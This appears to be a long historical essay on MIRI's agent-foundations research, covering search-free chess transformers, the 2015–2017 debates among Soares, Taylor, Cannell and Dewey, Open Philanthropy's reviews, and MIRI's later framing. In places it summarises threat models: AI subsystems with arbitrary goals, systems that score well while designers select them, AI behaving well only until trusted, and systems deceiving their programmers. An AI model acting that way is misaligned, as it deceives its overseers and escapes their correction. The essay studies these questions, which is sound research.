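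Researchers have since built chess programs that don't search a tree when they play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to judge chess moves. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates. Stockfish spent up to 50 milliseconds on each, so a single copy would have needed about 8,864 days to produce them all.

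The largest network has 270 million adjustable numbers. Given a position s and a legal move a, it outputs probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>128</sub> that Stockfish's estimate falls in each of 128 equal intervals between 0 and 100 percent. If z<sub>k</sub> is the chance of winning that interval k stands for, the value of the move is

Q(s, a) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> z<sub>k</sub>

The program works this out for each legal move and plays the one with the highest value. It never generates the opponent's possible replies.

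It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, because almost every new game contains many that were not in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues also compared it with other programs in a tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles:

| Program | Searches while playing? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
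| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

A program can play very well without searching, but the best programs still search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) closed part of the gap in the same setup. It compares training labels that mark a single interval as correct with labels that spread some credit to nearby intervals. With the spread-out labels, the transformer caught up on the puzzles with AlphaZero using search.

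This isn't a clean counterexample to the chess analogy. Soares and Fallenstein said that designers need to understand trees, and Stockfish's designers understood them very well. Ruoss and colleagues used that understanding when they had Stockfish label their data, which in effect moved the search from the game to the training.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a network without Stockfish's labels, using 500 million games that an older network had played against itself. The new network chooses a move in one step, without evaluating each legal move separately, and reached a rating of 2347 on the same scale with about a thirtieth of the computation. But the older network had searched 600 positions before each move, so search still helped produce the training data. "Without search" also describes only the program around the new network, which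 may do something like looking ahead internally. Monroe and Chalmers mention other researchers' work on lookahead in an earlier version of their networks.

Ruoss and colleagues also included a weaker player that is a better test, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI trained this general language model to predict text and then to follow instructions, and no programmer gave it a search procedure. It had a rating of 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that other researchers have trained transformers on only the move lists of past games. The players who made those moves presumably looked ahead, but someone can train a network on the moves without knowing that.

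The same 2025 paper describes Stockfish 17, then the strongest engine, as still relying on search. Chess supports the usefulness claim quite well, because Shannon's idea helped people build better programs and still does.

### Why training escapes the rule

The rule is plausible for a hand-written chess program, because the programmer has to spell out how the computer gets from a position to a move. Poe didn't think a sequence of mechanical steps could do this, so he wouldn't have known what to write.

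A programmer who trains a network supplies only the network, a training procedure, and examples or some other way of scoring the output. Given a modern computer with this software and a large collection of chess games, Poe could train the network to predict the next move without ever thinking of a game tree. The result might not beat a grandmaster, but it would show that a machine can play chess. The rule fails because Poe needs only a way to recognize good moves, and the training finds a program that produces them.

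The post itself provides grounds for this objection. Soares's brute-force method searches through all programs up to some length for ones that fit the data, and "never peeks inside" them. Training a network is a search of the same general kind, but it is much less thorough and uses far less compute. His example of the box that scores answers about conversations even describes how a machine could become good at language without any programmer understanding language.

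For tasks that people can score, the rule does not support the claim that agent-foundations problems must be solved before building capable AI. If the rule only requires people to know how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, those who train networks already satisfy it, because they would search every program for one that scores well. The rule then gives them no reason to wait for MIRI's theory. If the rule instead requires them to understand the task itself, it is false for trained systems.

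The rule is stronger for goals that nobody can score, such as the diamond goal, and for deciding how far to trust a finished program. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish's estimates and puzzles with known solutions to measure how good their network was. Without such tools, Poe could do little more than count its wins. That would be good enough for chess, where test games resemble real games and losing does no harm. It would be much less reassuring for a machine that might behave differently once it was powerful.

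Still, a well-understood method can give wrong answers. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated the position as an easy win for itself, and its evaluation stayed clearly favorable for more than 100 moves. Their largest network doesn't search, and people understand its judgment far less well than Stockfish's search, but it gave the position a 76 percent chance of ending in a draw, and the game was drawn.

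Soares also appealed to history. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed the theory of computation before there were electronic computers, Shannon did the same for chess, and Andrey Kolmogorov resolved confusions about probability that had led philosophers and mathematicians into paradoxes. He added that DeepMind's founders had seen the completion of Shane Legg's thesis on machine intelligence as one of four signs that it was time to start working on general AI. These examples show that people can develop useful theory in advance, and that some people who wanted to build general AI valued such theory, but they don't show that practice has to wait for theory. Babbage, for example, had designed a general-purpose computer about a century before Turing's theory.

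### The programmer from the future

Three days after the post appeared, MIRI shared it on LessWrong, where Jacob Cannell, who favored building brain-like AI, objected to the whole approach. He said it reflected an older kind of computer science that looks for exact solutions, while modern machine learning was more like computer graphics, in which engineers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment. He also thought that unlimited computing power could make a problem conceptually harder, because a machine that tried to predict the distant future in full detail would face so many possibilities that it would be almost impossible to say which ones were good.

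Soares replied that he wasn't looking for exact solutions, and would be astonished if the answer didn't involve a lot of statistics. He added that if extra computing power was unhelpful, one could just not use it. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, answered that assuming unlimited computing power might still lead researchers to look in the wrong places. Sotala argued that a machine with limited power would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and would never have a single complete model of the world in which to search for carbon atoms.

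Cannell had also said that the most interesting solutions are often too complex for formal analysis. Soares disagreed and pointed to Pearl's graphical models, as Yudkowsky had in 2007. The designers of expert systems, programs from the 1970s that reasoned from hand-written rules, could have made the same claim before those models existed. Soares thought AI was still missing several tools of similar importance.

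To show what he meant, he imagined a programmer from the future who knows how to build general AI, and asking them how the AI makes its multi-level model of the world. He wrote that he "strongly" expected the programmer to describe how to set up the system and what data to give it, and then walk him through how it discovers general relativity. He wasn't sure what Cannell expected, but one possibility he mentioned was that the programmer would not know either, and would say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

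This is the clearest evidence that Soares held the understanding-first forecast in 2015. It is a forecast because he had considered the alternative and didn't call it impossible. It was partly right. His programmer describes a system that learns its model from large amounts of data, and today's developers can explain how they set up and train their networks. But they generally can't explain the reasoning by which a large network reaches a difficult conclusion.

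The forecast is hard to reconcile with Soares's 2016 comments to Open Philanthropy, in which he did not expect developers to have a principled understanding of their systems' reasoning. He may have changed his mind, or he may have expected the future programmer to understand how to make a system model the world without having the deeper theory that MIRI wanted.

Cannell didn't choose the big neural net either. He expected the programmer to describe a mixture of brain-like networks and other learned circuits, and to have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". He thought the programmer could even point to a change of goal as it spread through a particular part of the artificial brain. He and Soares disagreed about whether theory or experiment would lead to general AI, but both expected its builders to understand how it worked.

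Sotala came closer than Soares to claiming that capable AI depends on solving an agent-foundations problem. He restated the diamond problem as getting a machine to connect its models, so that "carbon" in a rough model matches the right arrangement of particles in a detailed one and the machine's goal still refers to it. He thought people would have to solve this "in order to have any kind of AGI in the first place". But he concluded that experimental machine learning was best suited to the problem and that AI researchers would naturally solve it even if they weren't worried about risk, which would give MIRI less reason to work on it.

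His argument combines two requirements. A capable machine does need to relate a rock to its atoms, or it will be bad at chemistry and engineering, but a network can learn this in training without its developers solving anything in MIRI's sense. The second requirement is that the machine's goal stay attached to the right things as its models change. A machine could be very good at chemistry and still fail at this, so ordinary capability research might not solve it.

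David Krueger's comment best anticipated later AI. He wrote that people understood the methods of machine learning fairly well but not the solutions those methods found. He expected learning algorithms to gain more autonomy and their solutions to become more opaque, and thought this mattered for safety because the solutions determine how a system behaves. He also doubted that experiments would be enough, since an AI might behave well only until people trusted it.

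Another commenter wrote that he knew of nobody who sincerely believed superintelligent AI made from deep neural networks was imminent, except perhaps one poorly informed person on Reddit. In 2025 someone replied that the remark had become "deeply ironic" in less than ten years.

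## The 2017 exchanges among Taylor, Soares and Dewey

By the end of 2016 MIRI had published two agendas and a good deal of explanation, but even sympathetic readers had trouble saying exactly why the theory mattered. In 2017 Jessica Taylor and Daniel Dewey each wrote down the argument for it as they understood it. Taylor worked at MIRI and was the lead author of its machine-learning agenda. Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had begun funding MIRI the year before. Soares answered both in public. In his answer to Taylor he denied, more plainly than he had before, that agent-foundations problems had to be solved before anyone could build capable AI.

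### Taylor's argument

Taylor wrote her account after talking to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher outside MIRI, and then to Soares. She began by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning in an AI system: *top-level reasoning*, which the system does in a way its designers understand, and *subsystem reasoning*, which the top-level process produces and which the designers by default don't understand as an algorithm.

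AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, illustrates both top-level and subsystem reasoning. Its designers wrote the top-level reasoning, which consists of a procedure that searches through ways the game might continue and another that has the program play against itself and adjust its neural networks to play better. One of the networks looks at a position and suggests moves, using rules that nobody wrote. It may be doing something like predicting what each move will lead to, which would be subsystem reasoning.

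Taylor thought that the parts of AlphaGo that people understood explained most of its strength, but that this needn't be true of every system. One of her examples was a system that breeds programs to play video games by keeping the high scorers and combining them. The designers understand the breeding process, but with enough computing power, the programs could become far better reasoners than that process, and their reasoning would then determine what the system does.

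She was mainly concerned with good *consequentialist reasoning*, which means choosing actions well by working out their consequences. People can predict roughly what other people will do, carry out plans that take years, and acquire skills or money because these will help later. The AI systems of 2017 could not. She put MIRI's main concern in five steps:

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts (acts big enough to change the world's course) will use good consequentialist reasoning.
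2. If AI development goes on as usual, this reasoning won't be at the top level.
3. So these systems will do their good reasoning in subsystems.
4. Subsystem reasoning of this kind will probably come with a more or less random goal, which won't match human interests.
5. So the first systems capable of pivotal acts will have the wrong goals, and the result will be a catastrophe.

Taylor's main reason for step 2 was that nobody had a theory of good reasoning, even in principle, and nobody seemed likely to develop one without a concerted effort. The systems in step 3 are therefore highly capable even though nobody has solved the theory. If solving it were a prerequisite for building highly capable AI, these systems could not exist, and the argument would fail at step 3.

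### Where the argument could fail

Step 3 follows from the two before it. Readers found reasons to doubt all the others.

Cotton-Barratt was most skeptical of step 1. He expected the first systems capable of pivotal acts to reason only within certain domains, just as AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves but not about consequences in the physical world. People could then do the general reasoning themselves and use AI as a tool. He granted, though, that some domains might be broad enough to be dangerous. Taylor also had some doubts about step 1, but she worried that people using limited tools would be much less effective than a system that did the general reasoning itself.

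Another reader asked whether the argument needed step 1, since a system that reasons badly, or only about some things, can also have the wrong goals. If systems that reason badly are dangerous too, there is more to worry about than Taylor said, but a theory of *good* reasoning is a less obvious remedy.

Step 2 would fail if designers continued to understand the reasoning their systems mainly relied on. AlphaGo's search already handles a small part of logical uncertainty, and its designers' lack of a formal theory of the subject caused no obvious trouble. Taylor thought later algorithms could conceivably handle larger parts in the same way, and that tacit understanding might be enough for researchers. She and Cotton-Barratt both thought this might or might not work, while MIRI had a strong intuition that it wouldn't. Developers still can't explain most of the reasoning inside their large networks,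 so MIRI's intuition has held up fairly well.

Cotton-Barratt was torn about step 4. He thought that because designers keep the systems that do what they want, this selection might push a system's goals toward something reasonable. Taylor replied that it wouldn't constrain the goals much, because systems with very different ultimate goals can have the same reasons to behave well. A program whose goal is to help its designers and one whose goal is to cover the world in paperclips both benefit from scoring highly while the designers are choosing between them. She acknowledged that a system might acquire the right goal if its survival depended directly on how well it did the task, but thought this unlikely.

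Taylor's example of Solomonoff's ideal learner had surprised Cotton-Barratt and made him less sure of his view. Some of the programs this learner considers as hypotheses contain intelligent reasoners with goals of their own. Taylor thought that, with enough computation, such reasoners would come to dominate the learner. In his research program, Christiano was trying to get around step 4 by finding ways to align "messy" systems even though their good reasoning happens in subsystems.

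As for step 5, wrong goals lead to catastrophe only if the system is very powerful. Taylor said the phrase "capable of pivotal acts" was meant to imply this. Cotton-Barratt answered that acts that make the world safer might become possible before acts that destroy it, and that possibly no single system would ever be capable of a pivotal act. Taylor agreed that the argument gets messier with many systems, but one of her concerns was that those with bad goals would find a way to cooperate.

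Someone could accept all five steps and still see no reason to work on decision theory. Taylor conceded that nobody had cleanly argued that MIRI's topics were the right way to study good reasoning. One could instead think about how to train systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it. She thought MIRI's choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. She also pointed out that a system whose designers understand its reasoning still needs the right goal, so this research could never be all of alignment. The five steps therefore give much stronger support to the view that people need to understand good reasoning to trust AI than to the view that they need solutions to MIRI's four problems.

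### Soares's correction

Taylor ended by attributing to MIRI the intuition that good consequentialist reasoning has a small core, which theorists can discover and which is "important for AI capabilities". Soares had already told her in person that this wasn't quite his view, and he repeated this in a comment.

He did think that good reasoning has a short description, or what he and Taylor called low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that specifies a thing). But he valued the description because it would better equip people to design systems that reason "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He wrote that he would be "less worried by a decent margin" if he thought designers had to understand good consequentialist reasoning to build a highly capable AI system.

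In a related post about MIRI's disagreement with Christiano, Taylor gave the example of a black-box neural network trained to make predictions about mathematics. The network may predict well, but its developers are as confused about logical uncertainty as they were before, because the answer is somewhere in whatever the network has learned. She contrasted this with minimax, the rule that Shannon applied to chess. A person can imagine following its steps, and so can explain why a program that approximates minimax chose its move. Soares confirmed that intuitions like these were among his main reasons for the research.

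Taylor replied to his correction that she had meant the core of good reasoning must appear somewhere in a highly capable system (the embodiment claim), not that designers must understand the core for the system to be highly capable. She asked Soares whether that seemed right and, in case it didn't, offered the weaker claim that the core might be the correct high-level description of any highly capable system, so that designers would need it to understand how the system behaves.

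Soares found the embodiment claim "pretty plausible", at least for designs that people could find, but he wasn't very confident of it and didn't rest his argument on it. He said the alternative didn't address his concern either. He expected that people could, without understanding good reasoning, build systems that reasoned well enough to give their owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. His concern was that such systems would be much harder to align.

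The previous year, one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had guessed at a different link between the theory and capable systems. The reviewer suggested that MIRI might expect agents able to modify themselves to eventually rewrite themselves to fit a good theory of reasoning, so it was safer to start with agents that already fit it. Soares called this relatively plausible but not high on his list of concerns. He was more worried about a related possibility, that an advanced system has reasons to correct its own irrationalities, so any safety measure that depends on the system staying irrational in some respect may stop working.

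Soares worried that people would build capable systems they didn't understand, which could happen whether good reasoning is simple or messy. He also hoped that theorists could find a description of good reasoning that designers could use, but this depends on the description being reasonably short. One reader of Taylor's post agreed that subsystems would become smarter than the top level, but expected them to be "a pile of hacks" with no simple, complete description. If that reader was right, Soares's worry still applies, but theorists may not find a description short enough for designers to use.

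### Why the warning needs AI without the theory

Soares's remark about being less worried rests on an argument. MIRI warned that people might build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it trustworthy. If nobody can build powerful AI without the theory, capability cannot get ahead of the theory.

MIRI warned that someone might build highly capable AI before anyone has the theory, and that the system might not deserve trust. The alignment-prerequisite claim supports this warning, since it implies that a system built without the theory probably wouldn't deserve trust. But if the capability-prerequisite claim is true, nobody can build such a system without the theory, so a person who believes that claim can't consistently give the warning.

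The capability claim would also have given MIRI a reason not to publish its results. If careless companies lacked only the theory to build powerful AI, publishing the theory would enable them to build it. MIRI could still have published if it thought the theory would also make those companies' systems trustworthy, but Taylor's point about goals shows that it didn't think the theory was enough for that.

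Soares wrote that he would be *less* worried, but some worry would remain. People could solve the theory of reasoning, build a powerful system that they understood, and still give it a bad goal. They would at least know what they were doing, which may be why he put the difference at only "a decent margin".

We also can't tell from his denial how large he thought p was. Even if he had put p at 5 percent, the warning would have been worth giving because the stakes were so high. His 2015 forecast that the builders of general AI would understand it suggests a low figure, but his 2016 comments to Open Philanthropy suggest a much higher one.

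In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger explained on MIRI's behalf that it studied decision theory because of gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning, not to make sure that AI systems would use a particular decision theory. He added that trial and error might be enough to build a machine that reasons with probabilities, even if its makers had no working understanding of probability theory, since evolution had produced people by trial and error.

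The critic, who worked on machine learning, agreed with Bensinger but had no plans to take up decision theory. If people can't build powerful AI without agent foundations, the critic wrote, then it's "not a big loss" if nobody works on agent foundations right now. The critic was worried about a world where people can build it without agent foundations and the result is a catastrophe, and was asking which research would help most in that world. The critic thought that agent foundations probably wouldn't help much with the first powerful systems, which might not resemble the good reasoners that MIRI studied and might arrive before anyone had solved the problems.

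A commenter called gsastry asked what it would mean for the research not to apply to a system. The critic answered that people who want to understand AlphaGo, or OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, learn little from updateless decision theory or logical induction and do better with ordinary machine-learning ideas. Someone else replied that older theories of the same general kind, such as probability theory and game theory, have a lot to do with how people build such programs. That is a fair defense of the claim that the research is useful, but it leaves open whether MIRI's newer theories would ever be as useful as the older ones.

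The critic found it plausible that people need this sort of understanding to align systems *much* more powerful than themselves, but also found the opposite plausible. The critic expected the first powerful systems to be more modest, and thought people could make those safe with machine learning methods and then use them to help solve agent foundations. The critic and MIRI agreed that people could build capable AI without the theory, but disagreed about how soon trustworthy AI would need it.

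### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy had put a lot of effort into assessing this research before Dewey wrote about it. According to Open Philanthropy's announcement of its decision, MIRI submitted five results in 2016 that it considered especially notable from the previous eighteen months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favored work by newer staff.

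Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) shared the reading of the four results that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed them. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers and the staff responsible for the grant then met for a day to compare impressions.

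Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the questions that the advisers had to answer. They had to say what obstacle to developing *safe* AI each paper was meant to help with, whether the obstacle was real, and how promising the work was compared with other approaches to safe AI. None of these questions would make much sense as a test of whether anyone needed the results to build AI at all.

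The advisers answered in the same terms. One thought it likely that people would have to build systems "trained to reason well" whose reliability would have to be tested by experiment, and that MIRI's work on self-reference would then probably be irrelevant. Another saw only one obvious connection between logical uncertainty and safety, which was that systems people understand better in theory are likely to be safer, and considered this a relatively good reason to study it.

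An adviser who reviewed the paper on inductive coherence, one of the precursors of logical induction, preferred to study real systems and gave AlphaGo as an example. If a player can move from position A to a winning position B, then A is also a win, and a consistent program should rate it as one. The adviser was fairly certain that AlphaGo's ratings would become more consistent in this way with more search and training, and expected stronger results from studying that process than from the abstract theory. This is an objection to the usefulness claim, because if training makes a system's judgments more consistent anyway, designers have less need for a theory that describes the ideal.

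Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. They compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The paper on self-reference was an exception, and its outside reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

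Before the reviews, Soares gave a 60 percent chance that an outside reviewer would find the inductive coherence paper "meh", and 20 percent each for "good" and "bad".

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, a third of what it would have recommended per year if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible. It considered its judgment of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest to date.

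### Dewey's assessment

Dewey published his views in 2017 and warned that some of them were very likely mistaken. He understood MIRI, or at least Soares and Yudkowsky, to believe that an advanced AI system would very probably cause catastrophic harm unless researchers made significant progress on many of the problems in highly reliable agent design. They thought other approaches might be enough but didn't know of any that would be.

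He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this belief, but no attempt seemed both persuasive and faithful to MIRI's views. He gave a simpler argument instead. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, he argued, and past some point people may be unable to intervene. If they have no satisfying description of how such a system should reason and decide, they will probably make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. They should therefore start by working out that description.

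In this version, the designers build an advanced AI without knowing what they are doing. Dewey therefore attributed a form of the alignment-prerequisite claim to MIRI, but no claim about capability. His account is good evidence of what MIRI's staff were saying in private, because he had talked with them for years and they had commented on his draft. It is somewhat weaker because his job was to assess safety research, which gave him little occasion to ask what they thought about building AI in general.

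Dewey agreed with a good deal of the case. He accepted that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they had no description of a system that gave them confidence in it. He doubted that MIRI's research would supply the description. He gave these rough credences, two of them with question marks:

| Proposition | Dewey's credence |
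| --- | --- |
| The research will apply to early advanced AI | 25%? |
| A mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | About 20% |
| Other research looks more promising, especially on learning to reason from humans | 75%? |
| A mature version would significantly help, given the other research people will do | About 10% |

Dewey's main doubt was whether the theory would apply. MIRI wanted to describe each aspect of reasoning with a complete set of principles, and he knew of no case where anyone had used such a description to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's learner were the closest precedents, but he found only that two accomplished machine-learning researchers considered AIXI a useful source of inspiration. One might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's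 learner, but the description might not help explain how the network works or how it might fail.

He also thought that if the research were very promising, more AI researchers would have taken it up. Social distance could explain some of their indifference, since MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style. Dewey took this possibility seriously because he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had embraced it. But AI researchers had shown much more interest in other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, so he didn't think social distance was the whole explanation.

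The alternative Dewey favored drew heavily on Christiano's ideas. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people in unfamiliar situations. The system could then do something very harmful only through a series of steps, each of which people would endorse. Dewey thought it wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgment. In his view, even a vague understanding of people is enough to work out that they don't want to be killed, and a system that starts with roughly the right idea will ask when it is unsure.

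If this worked, people would have capable and trustworthy AI without the theory, and the alignment-prerequisite claim would be false. Dewey wasn't certain it would work. He thought parts of MIRI's agenda, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary to make the approach reliable, and he called this the main way they could become "prerequisites" for it. He hoped that if people did need the theory, failures in earlier systems would reveal this in time, though he admitted that some failures might appear only in very powerful systems.

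Dewey thought a 10 percent chance of being very helpful was enough reason to continue some of this research, particularly since few other funders would pay for it. He thought MIRI was about the right size. Open Philanthropy went further later that year and granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach in 2016 (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

### Soares's reply to Dewey

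Soares thought Dewey's simple case was a decent summary, but he changed the part about minor mistakes. He was thinking of choices that look small early in the design and make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Decades later, this was still a major source of security holes. He didn't expect AI code to need to be free of bugs or proven safe.

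He expected theory to help people avoid such choices in a general way. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because every realistic reasoner has to deal with it, and because people who understand how a system does this have a better chance of keeping it directed at what they want. That understanding would be hard to improvise late in development, and without the theory people would have to rely more on guesswork and trial and error. MIRI didn't choose the problem with a particular disaster in mind. When Dewey asked for examples of foreseeable failures that the research would address, MIRI answered that a better understanding of, for example, counterfactual reasoning should help people deal with many failures at once, including systems that deceive their programmers.

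Soares also said that if a design had a serious flaw, the most likely result was that the system wouldn't work. He said that if a safety-conscious team asked MIRI how its project would probably fail, the two most likely answers would be that the team would hit "a capabilities roadblock" and never achieve general AI, or that it would easily see that its system was misaligned but couldn't work out how to fix it in a reasonable time.

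Soares clearly thought that general AI was hard to build and that most ways of getting the design wrong would produce something useless. But he didn't say that the team would get stuck for lack of MIRI's theory, or that every other team would get stuck in the same place, so the roadblock doesn't show that he considered the theory a prerequisite for building capable AI. The team that could see its system was misaligned had got past the capabilities roadblock and still didn't know how to align what it had built.

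## How MIRI and its critics restated the case, 2018–2022

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue about people who may soon build something powerful without knowing how to direct it. MIRI published it on its website. The dialogue is set in a world that has airplanes but never had an Isaac Newton. Nobody there knows calculus, and Alfonso, the skeptic, thinks the Sun circles the Earth. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. Alfonso thinks she should be testing fins with airplane engineers.

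### Launching a rocket and aiming it

Alfonso wants to point a rocket at the Moon and steer on the way up. Beth tells him that a rocket pointed at the Moon doesn't go to the Moon, and that nobody knows what path would get it there. She doesn't think it matters whether Google, the US government or North Korea launches it.

The missing mathematics is for aiming the rocket, and Beth never claims that anyone needs it to get a rocket off the ground. She suspects that steering fins will stop working once a rocket is high enough, a worry that makes sense only if rockets can climb that high without the mathematics. The rocket's height corresponds to how capable an AI is, and its destination to what the AI ends up pursuing, so Beth is making the alignment-prerequisite claim.

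Her research seems to have as little to do with rockets as MIRI's had to do with neural networks. She wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth and passes through its starting point again and again. Yudkowsky called this the "tiling positions" problem, after MIRI's tiling agents. Newton's physics solves it quickly. On an ideal Earth of radius R with no air, a ball circling at speed v accelerates toward the center at v²/R. Gravity has to supply exactly that acceleration, g, so

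v²/R = g, and v = √(gR) ≈ 7.9 kilometers per second

In the story, Beth works on the cannon problem because anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find it easy, and it alarms her that she can't solve it. Nobody plans to launch a rocket from a cannon, and the answer wouldn't help anyone build an engine.

MIRI had already used the comparison in *Safety Engineering, Target Selection, and Alignment Theory* (2015), so it was not a response to the progress of deep learning in the late 2010s. The paper used it to answer people who asked what would go wrong with a rocket if nobody developed calculus. They doubted that a pilot would miss the Moon for lack of a faster way to add up tiny vectors. MIRI replied, as Soares would to Dewey in 2017, that it didn't work on logical uncertainty with a particular disaster in mind.

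Soares and Fallenstein had written that systems built from poorly understood heuristics were unlikely to be aligned. Beth goes further, saying that a design might work if people can reason rigorously about why it should work in principle, but that with anything less "it definitely won't work in real life". She puts the current chance of success at roughly zero.

The dialogue contains little argument for such a strong claim. Much depends on whether people could correct a powerful AI as they go along, which is Alfonso's plan. Beth says the rocket's fins may fail and offers to explain why, but the conversation moves on. *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy*, a later reply, grants that Newtonian mechanics would be quite useful for reaching the Moon, but points out that engineers also had to solve many other problems, often at least as hard. The theory could still be necessary, but this gives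 people less reason to put most of their effort into it.

The analogy also invites the capability reading, although MIRI feared an AI that worked extremely well but had the wrong goals. A Moon rocket that can't reach the Moon has failed as a rocket, so a reader might conclude that AI built without the theory would not work.

### What embedded agency was for

Later that month, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) began an illustrated series about agents that are part of their environment with *Embedded Agents*. They asked readers to imagine wanting to build a robot that learns for itself, and said that besides the engineering, people still have to work out what building such a machine would even mean. Someone who stopped reading there could easily think that engineers need the answer before they can build the robot.

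The series covers decision theory, world-models, robust delegation (how an agent can trust a successor or helper smarter than itself) and subsystem alignment (how to keep an agent's parts from working against each other). In a comment under the Alignment Forum copy of *Embedded Agents*, the leader of MIRI's agent foundations team called the series a "refactoring" of the earlier agenda, with mostly the same problems. MIRI had previously presented these problems as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI. The series united them around curiosity about how an embedded agent could work at all.

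In the paper based on the series, Demski and Garrabrant described their subject as obstacles to *formalizing* good reasoning. Such obstacles needn't prevent anyone from building a system that reasons well, just as bakers made bread rise for thousands of years before anyone could explain what yeast does.

The series ends with MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, which says people work on these problems so that the builders of general AI can understand their systems, analyze what happens inside them and be confident about how they will behave. It also predicts that researchers probably won't solve most of the problems just by trying to make systems more capable. Evolution built human brains by brute-force search, which required no understanding of these problems.

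That prediction fits the claim that solving agent-foundations problems is a prerequisite for alignment, but not the claim that it is a prerequisite for capability. Demski and Garrabrant stated even the alignment claim cautiously. They said developers who build powerful systems with confused concepts would be in a bad position, and that better concepts would let people rely less on trial and error. They acknowledged a long debate about which insights people need, but chose not to enter it.

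They also explained why they preferred to present the problems as puzzles. Presenting them as a safety strategy had led readers to try to connect each problem to a particular accident, as if MIRI expected a future AI to be "too Bayesian" or thought someone would write one in formal logic. The new presentation avoids this misunderstanding but gives a skeptical reader less to check, because knowing that decision theory is puzzling is little help in judging whether it makes AI safer.

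### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, rejected outright the claim that agent-foundations problems had to be solved before anyone could build capable AI. He thought that the ideas of "optimization" and of "aiming" it were still too confused for the precision that safety would require. He worried that people could "hill-climb" to general AI without ever making these ideas coherent, by making many small changes and keeping the ones that helped. Evolution did this, and so does gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Soares warned that people might reach general AI through huge amounts of gradient descent and then find that it was pursuing something other than what they had trained it to do.

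Several MIRI staff helped write the post, which describes the aim of their research as *deconfusion*. Soares explained this as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. As an example, he said that at ten he couldn't see how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. By twenty he could, even though he was a weaker mathematician than the best of 1700, because later mathematicians had cleared up the confusion and he could learn from them.

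Soares's other examples show how far people can get while still confused. Archimedes did useful work in calculus about two thousand years before it existed as a subject. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena and recorded them in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares used these cases to show that fields grow quickly once someone has made the ideas precise. This supports a claim that precise theory is useful, but the same cases count somewhat against any claim that it has to come first.

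MIRI had also begun looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be easier to understand and align. It didn't expect the alternative to compete with machine learning on speed or convenience, and Soares wrote that the new algorithms wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. In December 2020 he reported that the effort had largely failed. That failure doesn't show whether aligned AI needs such an alternative.

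From 2018, MIRI kept most new results to itself unless it saw a specific reason to release them. It did this partly because it feared that a discovery about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI.

MIRI's insights might resemble interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. For a quantity between 2 and 3, it gives a square root between 1.41 and 1.74. The range shows how large the error could be, but interval arithmetic doesn't make the calculation faster. If the insights were like that, MIRI could publish them widely at no risk.

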